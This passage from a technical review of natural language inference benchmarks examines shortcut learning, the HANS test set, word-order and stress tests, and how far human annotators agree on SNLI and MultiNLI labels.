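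Their best-known figure is that 98.7% of MultiNLI's matched development pairs have at least one shuffled version that RoBERTa labels correctly, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 90.6%. This figure is weak evidence about the model, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random for each version would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries and so score practically 100%.

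The average over shuffled versions is more useful. For pairs that RoBERTa originally labelled correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. For pairs that it originally got wrong but that had at least one correctly labelled version, the share was 38.3%. Its accuracy on a randomly shuffled pair is therefore about 67%, which is about 23 points lower than on the original pairs but far above the 33% expected from guessing. Older networks depend even less on word order. InferSent, a BiLSTM encoder, correctly labelled 84.2% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had originally got right.

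If a model scores about 67% on scrambled sentences, most of the benchmark's pairs can't be testing grammar. Related words such as "boats", "bars" and "close" are often enough to choose the label, which is how the decomposable attention model could do well on SNLI while ignoring word order. But this doesn't show that RoBERTa ignores word order in normal sentences. A model that must label scrambled sentences can only make its best guess from the words, and a person might do the same.

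Sinha and colleagues asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, and the experts scored 58.1% and 37.8%. These scores can't be fairly compared with RoBERTa's 100%, because Sinha and colleagues chose only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The low human scores do show that shuffled pairs are hard to read. RoBERTa was also very confident in many of its answers, which a careful reader of jumbled sentences wouldn't be.

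Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found similar effects on other language tasks where models had a sensible way to reject nonsense, such as answering "not entailment" in the RTE data from GLUE. They took pairs that three pretrained networks had labelled correctly and shuffled the words in one sentence. On average, the networks kept the correct label for 75.7% of the RTE pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and for 89.4% on QNLI, in which a model decides whether a passage answers a question. When Pham and colleagues instead swapped two nouns, which leaves a grammatical sentence that often means something else, the networks kept 85.9% of their correct answers on RTE and 94.3% on QNLI. This is more worrying than the results for shuffled words because the model has a proper sentence to read, though a swap doesn't always change the correct label.

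Models can easily learn to treat shuffled sentences differently. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs while it learned the normal ones. The share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that the model labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. As with the swapped premises, accuracy on the normal benchmark barely changed despite the large change in behaviour, going from 90.5% to 90.8%. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to mark shuffled text as invalid, which made them much more sensitive to word order. But recognising a jumble is easier to learn than working out who did what to whom, so these methods don't guarantee that a model uses word order to understand a normal sentence.

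### Replacing the premise with pictures

Ignatev and colleagues tried to avoid learned text cues by not training on inference pairs. They used DALL-E 3 or Stable Diffusion to generate an image from each premise, then compared the image with the hypotheses in two ways. In the first, a model that measures how well a text fits an image ranked the three hypotheses for each premise. The best fit was labeled entailment, the middle one neutral and the worst contradiction. In the second, GPT-4o chose the labels based on the image.

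| Method | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Hard neutral pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, text only | 98.9% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 96.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o with a DALL-E picture as premise | 90.6% | 74.7% | 42.8% |
| Ranking by fit with a DALL-E picture | 70.3% | 69.1% | 60.0% |

Ranking by fit almost closes the gap between easy and hard pairs, mainly because it does much worse on the easy ones. It also has an advantage over ordinary models because it assumes that each group of three hypotheses has one of each label. When GPT-4o gets a picture in place of the premise, the gap is 16 points, as large as RoBERTa's. GPT-4o still reads the hypothesis as text, so the cues in the hypothesis remain.

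The pictures work worst for neutral pairs. One SNLI premise describes three men standing on grass by the water, and the hypothesis puts them by a lake. The premise doesn't specify the kind of water, but a picture has to show a lake, a river or the sea. Ignatev and colleagues generated five pictures for each premise, hoping that such details would vary, but the generators tended to produce the same ones every time.

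## Test sets built around a single kind of inference

Hiding the premise or shuffling the words shows how much a model depends on cues, but not which inferences it can draw. To find that out, researchers need groups of pairs whose labels depend on one thing, such as negation or who did what to whom. They can sort the pairs they already have or write new ones.

### Sorting existing pairs

Williams and colleagues grouped MultiNLI's development pairs by features such as negation, modal verbs and verbs of belief, and scored their three baselines on each group. On nearly every feature, a model's accuracy was within about three points of its average. These scores do not establish that the models handled "should" and "believe" as well as everything else, because pairs were grouped by whether such words occur in them, even if the label did not depend on those words. Every group also contains the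 cues to the label that crowd workers left in their hypotheses. A model that ignores modal verbs could therefore score as evenly across the groups as one that understands them.

Some groups in the 1,000 development pairs that Nangia and colleagues tagged are also too small to measure accuracy precisely. Only about 25 pairs contain a conditional, but for a model that is 70% accurate, a margin of error of three points would require about 900 pairs per feature, nearly the whole sample.

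Sorting also can't add pairs that a collection lacks. Every model in the first SNLI experiments confused a dog biting a man with a man biting a dog. This was an early sign of a problem, but one pair can't show whether the error is systematic, and crowd workers rarely wrote others like it.

### HANS and its three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote such pairs in bulk. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three shortcuts that they suspected models of learning from MultiNLI. Each shortcut treats a hypothesis as entailed because of how its words relate to those of the premise:

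| Shortcut | Treats as entailed | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | MultiNLI training pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
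| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is a special case of word overlap, so the counts for word overlap include those for the other two.

The shortcuts usually work. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, the overlap shortcut is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the other two are right for about 95%. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) recounted the overlap pairs in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* and found nearly the same imbalance, with 2,139 entailed pairs and 241 others.

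In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else, so the 261 pairs discourage the shortcut less than their number suggests.

The shortcut barely lowers the benchmark score either. The 261 pairs are less than 0.07% of the training data. If such pairs are equally rare among the 9,815 matched development pairs, there are six or seven of them, and a model that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point. One similar development pair has a premise in which a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses. McCoy and colleagues later tested 100 copies of BERT, and every copy got this pair wrong.

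### How the pairs were made and what models did with them

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. One template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb, and the hypothesis "The N₂ V". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three shortcuts gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. With 1,000 pairs per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

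They took some care to rule out other reasons for failure. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, which avoids hypotheses like "The book read the student". Some pairs depend on which constructions a verb can appear in. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". For these pairs, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training data.

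HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but does not rule it out. A model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. They were the decomposable attention model, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, a network that combines words in the order given by a grammatical analysis of the sentence. All four were at least 92% accurate on the entailed pairs for each shortcut. On the non-entailed pairs, guessing would give 50%:

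| Model | MultiNLI test | Non-entailed, word overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A program that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS, and BERT averages only about 55% over the six groups. A model can therefore score just above 50% overall while getting nearly all of the non-entailment examples wrong.

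BERT's accuracy varied with sentence structure. It classified 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists" correctly, but 0% of pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeat the clause introduced by "if" or "unless", but never rejected one that repeats the main clause, such as "The lawyer danced" after "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

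People find HANS harder than MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the 95 who answered ten easy control questions correctly. These workers were 76% accurate, compared with the 92% that Mechanical Turk workers had scored on MultiNLI in another experiment. Three trained linguists scored 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts that HANS tests for probably don't explain their mistakes. Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers. In an older experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

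### One hundred copies of BERT

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from one training run, and other runs give different results. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned were almost equally accurate on MultiNLI, but on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs they ranged from 5% to 55%:

| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
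| Phrase after a preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

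Passives are the only kind in the table whose hypothesis keeps the premise's words in their original order, which may explain why no copy could handle them. Some copies had perhaps learned to predict entailment less often when the order changed, without learning how "were" and "by" affect a sentence's meaning. The copies also averaged only 5% on the subsequence pairs, which fits this explanation because those pairs always keep the order.

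Training led the copies to two kinds of solution, rather than to random variations on one, and MultiNLI accuracy can't distinguish the two. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that other researchers later compared the weights of these 100 models to see which ones connect through intermediate weights that still fit the training data well. This divided the models into nearly the same two groups as their scores on the overlap pairs did.

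A single HANS score is weak evidence of how well a training method works. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches the training data for shortcuts and then uses the product-of-experts technique to train BERT to rely on them less. It reports that accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. However, the 54.3% is an average of three runs with a spread of about 19 points, and it is only slightly better than guessing.

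### Missing examples or a limit of the network

Models could fail HANS because their training data rarely contradicts the shortcuts, or because the networks can't represent the relevant grammar. To test this, McCoy and colleagues expanded MultiNLI's training data with 30,000 pairs that followed HANS's templates but didn't appear in HANS. After this training, BERT and ESIM labelled practically every HANS pair correctly, and SPINN got at least 90% of each non-entailed group right. The decomposable attention model still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, which is unsurprising, since it ignores word order. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly for BERT and ESIM, but fell six points for the decomposable attention model and three for SPINN.

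A network that can learn the distinctions from 30,000 examples evidently has room to represent them. But it might have memorised the templates instead of learning any grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of pair out of the added examples and tested BERT on them afterwards:

| Kind of pair left out | Correct answer | BERT, MultiNLI only | BERT, with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
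| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Clause after "unless" or a similar word | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" or a similar word | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| Passive turned into the matching active sentence | entailment | 100% | 0% |
| "Probably" at the start of the premise, or a similar word | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly" at the start of the premise, or a similar word | entailment | 100% | 96% |

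BERT had learned to reject any clause that follows a word like "unless" or "because", which is right for "unless" but wrong for "because". It had also seen passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, and it rejected every entailed pair with a passive premise. In these cases the added data had replaced one crude rule with another. BERT did better with adverbs, distinguishing "probably" from "certainly" although the added examples contained neither kind of pair.

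The gains also partly carried over to a set of sentence pairs built by other researchers, in which the premise says that a cat is or isn't nastier than a dog and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. On the non-entailed pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data was largely to blame. Earlier work showed that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object, and brief training on MultiNLI is unlikely to have destroyed that ability. The network probably never learned from MultiNLI that the distinction matters for inference. In roughly the opposite experiment, Zhang and Pavlick trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on pairs in which every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on HANS's non-entailed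 overlap pairs fell towards zero.

The design of the network still matters. SPINN did better than ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the shortcuts, which a network with built-in grammatical structure can use. The 100 copies of BERT were also trained on identical data, yet some handled swapped subjects two thirds of the time and others never. This suggests that the data did not determine how the copies treated these sentences, and that the difference came down to chance. McCoy and colleagues point out that children hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar. They suggest that networks need either stronger built-in preferences or training data that covers more of the language.

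### Language models on HANS

Newer language models do much better on HANS, though the published scores are uneven. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several models on 3,000 HANS pairs per shortcut. The models received the task as an instruction, with no examples:

| Model | Entailed pairs, average | Non-entailed, word overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
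|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.6% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 68.8% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |

GPT-4 averaged about 90% over the six groups, well above the 76% of the Mechanical Turk workers. It made no mistakes on the overlap pairs, the group on which BERT had varied most. It did worst on the subsequence pairs, some of which also mislead human readers. Mistral-7B's high scores on non-entailed pairs mean less, because it also rejected almost half of the entailed ones.

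GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. Recent models got nearly all of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new pairs right, though those pairs don't target the three shortcuts.

Worked examples in the prompt can raise or lower a model's accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues included three MultiNLI pairs, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, and Llama 2 Chat 70B's fell from 40.7% to 3.6%. These drops do not necessarily show that the models learned a shortcut from the examples, since a model can also fail HANS by preferring one answer whatever the sentences are. ChatGLM3-6B, which was also tested, answered "entailment" to every HANS pair when it had examples, but it scored only 35.6% on MultiNLI, about what always giving one label would score.

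Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral that had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. These models did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with even one. The examples came from each test's own data, so those for HANS showed the models what its odd sentences look like. This may explain why the result differs from Yuan and colleagues'. Within each family, larger models scored higher.

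Memorised test pairs are unlikely to explain the good scores, because Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of two of their own models and found almost no trace of HANS's sentences. But *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.6% on HANS for a model with 14 billion weights that was trained partly on data from HANS. Such a score may not carry over to other sentences, as the added templates showed with BERT.

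Small models still do little better than guessing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. The same experiment amplified the parts of the network that link a word to a distant part of the sentence, as "book" is linked to "read" in "the book that she read". Multiplying their output by 1.5 raised the score to 54.9%. The gain is small but suggests that a model may hold grammatical information that it doesn't fully use when it picks a label.

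Boglioni and colleagues report scores between about 50% and 57% for OPT and OLMo2 models that they trained on only 32 SNLI pairs. These scores are weak evidence about shortcuts, because several of the models had barely learned SNLI itself.

### Adding phrases that should change nothing

Stress tests change MultiNLI pairs in ways that shouldn't affect the label. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues introduced these tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). One test adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also appear in the premise. The added phrase is always true, so the longer hypothesis is true exactly when the original is. A model that relies on word overlap should therefore miss some entailments.

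Yuan and colleagues built newer versions from 3,000 MultiNLI development pairs. For the negation test, they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, because "not" often marks a contradiction in the training data. For the position test, they inserted phrases such as "and red is red" five times at different places. For the style test, a program rewrote the premise in the language of the Bible.

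| Model (no examples in the prompt) | Original pairs | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 39.8% | 43.3% | 51.5% |

GPT-4 lost 31 points on the negation test. Giving it worked examples and asking it to reason step by step raised its score from 54.3% to 67.3%, so it can often work out that the added phrase is irrelevant.

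The drops probably overstate the models' weakness, because the correct label likely changes in some cases. A careful reader could call a hypothesis neutral when half of it is about colours, which the premise doesn't mention. Two of the phrases in the negation test, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", aren't logical truths. The program that imitates the Bible may also have altered the meaning of some premises. Yuan and colleagues use a logical argument to justify keeping the labels, but MultiNLI's labels record what ordinary readers conclude, and those readers might find these sentences confusing too.

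### Changing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) uses ordinary sentences and makes each hypothesis by replacing a single word in the premise. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" contradicts "A man is playing a piano" and entails "A man is playing an instrument." Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, the label depends on how the two words are related. A program made the replacements, and people checked all the results.

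Such a test isolates word knowledge better than HANS does, and its errors are easy to interpret. A model that labels the guitar pair an entailment either hasn't learned that guitars aren't pianos or hasn't used that fact. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) cite the result as one of several showing that small changes lead models into errors. They criticise the test because its replacements draw on a narrow range of words and changing only the hypothesis also changes the overlap between the sentences. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the unusual overlap as well as from missing word knowledge.

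Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people edit SNLI pairs by hand, changing the premise or hypothesis as little as possible to make a different label correct. The original and edited pairs share most of their words, so a cue in the unchanged part can't predict both labels correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger applied the same idea by rewriting premises while keeping the hypotheses fixed. Hand-editing is slow, and the edited pairs can require harder reasoning than the originals, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model relied on shortcuts.

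MERGE (Minimal Expression-Replacement Generalization) is designed to change sentence pairs as harmlessly as possible. It replaces a word that occurs in both sentences with the same new word in each. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "The dogs are outdoors", and the entailment still holds when "horses" replaces "dogs" in both sentences. The label, grammar, word overlap and most of the cues in the hypothesis stay the same, so a model that relies on shortcuts can still get the new pair right.

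Zgreabăn and colleagues took replacements from several language models that fill in hidden words, and kept a new word only if it passed these checks:

- The language model must rate it as more probable in its place than the original word.
- It must be the same part of speech.
- It must not already occur in the sentence.
- It must fit both the premise and the hypothesis.

They used only original pairs with at least 20 such variants, which left 2,222 pairs from SNLI's test set and 7,679 from MultiNLI's development sets. One of them checked 100 of the final variants from each set and found that between 91% and 100% were fluent and kept the original reasoning.

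Models did about as well on individual variants as on the original pairs. Differences appeared when Zgreabăn and colleagues scored all the variants of a pair together, counting the pair as correct only if the model got at least a certain share of them right. Their "matching threshold" is the share at which this score equals the model's accuracy on the original pairs, and it would be 100% for a fully consistent model. It was about 50% for most of the models, which included fine-tuned networks and two prompted language models, and the highest was 58%. They concluded that the models generalise poorly.

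The matching threshold is a misleading measure of how inconsistent a model is. Suppose a model gets every variant right for 88% of the pairs and every variant wrong for 8%. The other 4% are unstable, with the share of correct variants spread evenly between none and all. The model's ordinary accuracy is 88 + 2 = 90%. At a threshold of 50%, half of the unstable pairs count as correct, so the grouped score is also 90% and the matching threshold is 50%. Yet the model is inconsistent on only 4% of the pairs and would still score 88% if it had to get every variant right. The matching threshold would also be 50% if 40% of the pairs were unstable.

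The drop in the grouped score at high thresholds is better evidence. It was statistically significant at thresholds of 60% and above, and steepest for the two prompted models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. But requiring every variant to be right is a strict test. For pairs the models had originally labelled correctly, they also labelled 97% of the variants correctly. If the errors were spread at random, nearly half of all groups of 20 variants would contain at least one.

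Replacing verbs caused more trouble than replacing nouns or adjectives. This may be because a new verb changes what else is likely to be true of a scene more than a new noun does, though Zgreabăn and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Do failures on constructed sentences show a lack of understanding?

One defence of the models is that these sentences are rare. Few people write "The senators paid in the office danced", and a model that has never needed to analyse such a sentence may fail on it without lacking anything it needs for ordinary text. People also make mistakes on some of these sentences. Reasoning before answering can also help a model with difficult grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like the one in its title. On hard questions about deeply nested sentences with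 plausible content, Claude answered 18.0% correctly when it replied at once and 58.8% when it could reason first, so the low score was partly due to having to answer at once.

This defence doesn't cover every failure on HANS. "The judge called the lawyer" is a short, ordinary sentence, and anyone who understands it can see without special examples that the lawyer may not have called the judge. The argument for the task assumes that understanding two sentences is enough to judge whether one follows from the other. If so, a model that needs thousands of swapped pairs to learn that one doesn't follow from the other didn't understand them in the relevant sense.

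Yet the 100 copies of BERT began with the same pretrained weights, and so with the same knowledge of English. Some learned to use word order when labelling pairs, and others didn't. The failure therefore comes at least partly from the short training on MultiNLI, which rewarded the shortcut and the correct rule almost equally. A low score on HANS is good evidence that a particular trained classifier doesn't use grammar in its judgments, but weaker evidence that the pretrained network lacks knowledge of grammar.

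## How far people agree on the labels

A model that scored 100% on SNLI would match the majority label of five crowd workers on every test pair. How sensible that goal is depends on how often five other people would reach the same majority. Doubtful labels make several results harder to interpret, including the scores on the hard subset and on AFLite's filtered pairs.

### Five votes and a gold label

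The agreement figures that Bowman and colleagues report from relabelling SNLI are almost the same as those Williams and colleagues report for MultiNLI.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| One annotator's label matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| One annotator's label matches the writer's | 85.8% | 85.2% |

The 89% figure is too high to serve as human accuracy on SNLI, though people often treat it that way, because each annotator's own vote helped to set the gold label. Suppose that three annotators choose entailment and two choose neutral. The gold label is entailment, so the pair counts as 60% agreement. Yet no annotator agrees with a majority of the other four. For each one who chose entailment, the other four split two to two, and for each one who chose neutral, the others favour entailment by three to one. Five people who each tossed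 a coin to choose between two labels would match their own majority 69% of the time.

The published figures imply that about 58% of SNLI's relabelled pairs had a 5–0 vote, 26% had a 4–1 vote and 14% had a three-vote majority. An annotator therefore agreed with at least three of the other four about 79% of the time, compared with the usual figure of 89% for agreement between individual labels and the gold label.

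Bowman and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P* is how often two annotators give the same sentence pair the same label, and *P*ₑ is how often they would do so if they picked labels at random with the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. SNLI's overall kappa is 0.70. With three equally common labels, *P*ₑ is 1/3, so two annotators agreed about 1/3 + 0.70 × 2/3 = 80% of the time.

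Agreement on whether a given label applies, measured by kappa, is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Neutral is probably lowest because annotators choose it both when they doubt that a hypothesis follows from the premise and when they doubt that it conflicts with it.

### The human baseline on MultiNLI

A fairer human score comes from people whose votes didn't set the gold label. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, collected such scores for each task in GLUE, including MultiNLI. Their workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 development examples, and those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test examples per task, and Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote. About 2% of the MultiNLI pairs ended in a tie, which they broke in favour of the label more common in the development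 data. GLUE's organisers scored the answers against the hidden gold labels.

| | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five new workers | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| BERT (large) | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Majority of five, on pairs where all five agreed | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| BERT (large), on the same pairs | 96.4% | 90.8% |

In 2019 the workers were five to seven points ahead of BERT. The best fine-tuned models have since caught up, with T5 scoring 92.2% and UnitedSynT5 92.6%. These scores don't show that the models have overtaken people, since a human score of 92% on 500 pairs has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points.

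BERT had the advantage in training data, with 393,000 pairs against the workers' 20 practice examples. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on fewer pairs, its matched score fell to 76.4% with 5,000 and 61.8% with 500. They call their human estimate conservative because workers with more practice could have learned the labelling conventions better. But the workers' 92% comes from a majority vote, which cancels out individual lapses as an ensemble of networks does, so a typical person would score lower.

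Human baselines for other benchmarks are even less reliable. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises those of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Some of them are based on the majority vote of five workers on only 100 test items, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at 93% accuracy.

A model that scores "above human" on MultiNLI matches the majority vote of the original five workers more often than a second group of five workers does. It can do this without being better at inference, because it also learns the original workers' conventions and habits from its training pairs.

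### More raters and more context

If disagreement came only from careless or unlucky answers, ratings from more people would scatter around one true answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five collections, including SNLI, MultiNLI and one of the RTE sets. Fifty people rated each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After unreliable raters were removed, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

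For each pair they held out ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which represents one true answer plus noise. The other could use several bell curves if the ratings clustered around several answers. They then checked which model better predicted the held-out ratings. Where the models differed, the one with several curves usually did better, so the extra clusters were not due to chance in the sample. Most pairs had a single consensus, but in 20% of them a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight.

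Some of the splits among raters concerned the meaning of a word, such as whether swatting something is always forceful. Others could have come from missing context, since people who read an isolated sentence may imagine different situations. To check, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new items from 300 pairs of related words and had people rate them as bare words, as full sentences, and with a whole paragraph as the premise. Disagreement grew with context, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

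In one item, raters generally agreed that people who are boating may or may not be picnicking. When the premise was a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most of them moved towards contradiction, while a smaller group stayed near neutral. These two clusters probably don't come from raters tiring as they read longer texts, since tiredness should spread the ratings out. Clustering was stronger with sentences than with words, but did not increase further with paragraphs.

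In a 2026 experiment reported in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, five annotators labelled 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral, first with the caption as the premise and then with the photo it describes. All five agreed on 105 pairs with the caption and on 92 with the photo. With the photo, disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, but the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The 225 pairs over-represent neutral labels that change once people see the photo, so the share of unanimous votes would probably be higher in a random sample.

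The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6, averaging 5.39 on pairs they labeled unanimously and 4.67 on pairs where they split three to two. People on both sides of a split were therefore fairly sure of their answers, and most of the minority votes were probably not guesses.

### A hundred labels for each pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 development pairs, 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI's matched set. They chose pairs whose gold label had only three of the five original votes, so the collection, ChaosNLI, covers about the most disputed 15% of each set.

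Careless work might explain greater disagreement, so workers were screened strictly. Each had to label five easy pairs correctly, then pass a training round. After that, about one pair in ten was a hidden check on which nearly everyone agrees, and workers who scored below 75% on these checks could not continue.

The new majority differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In some cases the five original votes were far from general opinion. In one pair, the premise is about a woman sitting on a bench "wearing headphones", and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. In a MultiNLI pair, the premise is that a character sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that Adrin was preparing to fire. The gold label is neutral, but 94 of 100 workers chose entailment.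 In other cases opinion is divided. For a premise about a person gliding "with a huge parachute attached to them" and the hypothesis that the person is "falling to safety with the parachute", half of the workers chose entailment and half chose neutral.

These changes affect 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's matched development set. If the test sets are similar, a model that always gave the answer most people give would score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI. UnitedSynT5 is close to those limits, with 94.7% on SNLI and 92.6% on MultiNLI. Some of these changes may come from the new workers' shorter instructions, in which case the limits are a little higher.

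Nie, Zhou and Bansal also asked another 100 people to label 200 pairs from each half of the collection. This makes it possible to compare a model with a large group of people on two sets of reference labels.

| | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) matches the gold label | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| Majority of 100 other people matches the gold label | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa (large) matches the new majority | 78.7% | 63.5% |
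| Majority of 100 other people matches the new majority | 94% | 86% |

On the disputed MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa is as accurate as 100 people when scored against the original gold labels, but 22 points less accurate when scored against the majority label of a different 100 people. A researcher who had only the gold labels would conclude that the model is as good as people on these pairs, even though it is much worse than people at predicting what most people think.

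The disputed pairs also account for a large share of the errors on the full benchmarks. RoBERTa misses about 380 of the SNLI pairs and 520 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Judging by its usual scores of 92.6% on SNLI and 90.8% on MultiNLI, that is about half of its errors on SNLI and nearly 60% on MultiNLI. It is right on about 95% of the pairs outside ChaosNLI.

Within ChaosNLI too, models are less accurate on pairs that people disagree about more. Nie, Zhou and Bansal sorted the pairs by entropy, which measures how evenly the labels spread over the three options. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, sometimes below the score for always giving the most common label. They concluded that comparing models on the most disputed pairs may be pointless, since predicting the majority label there is close to guessing.

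### One pair, three answers

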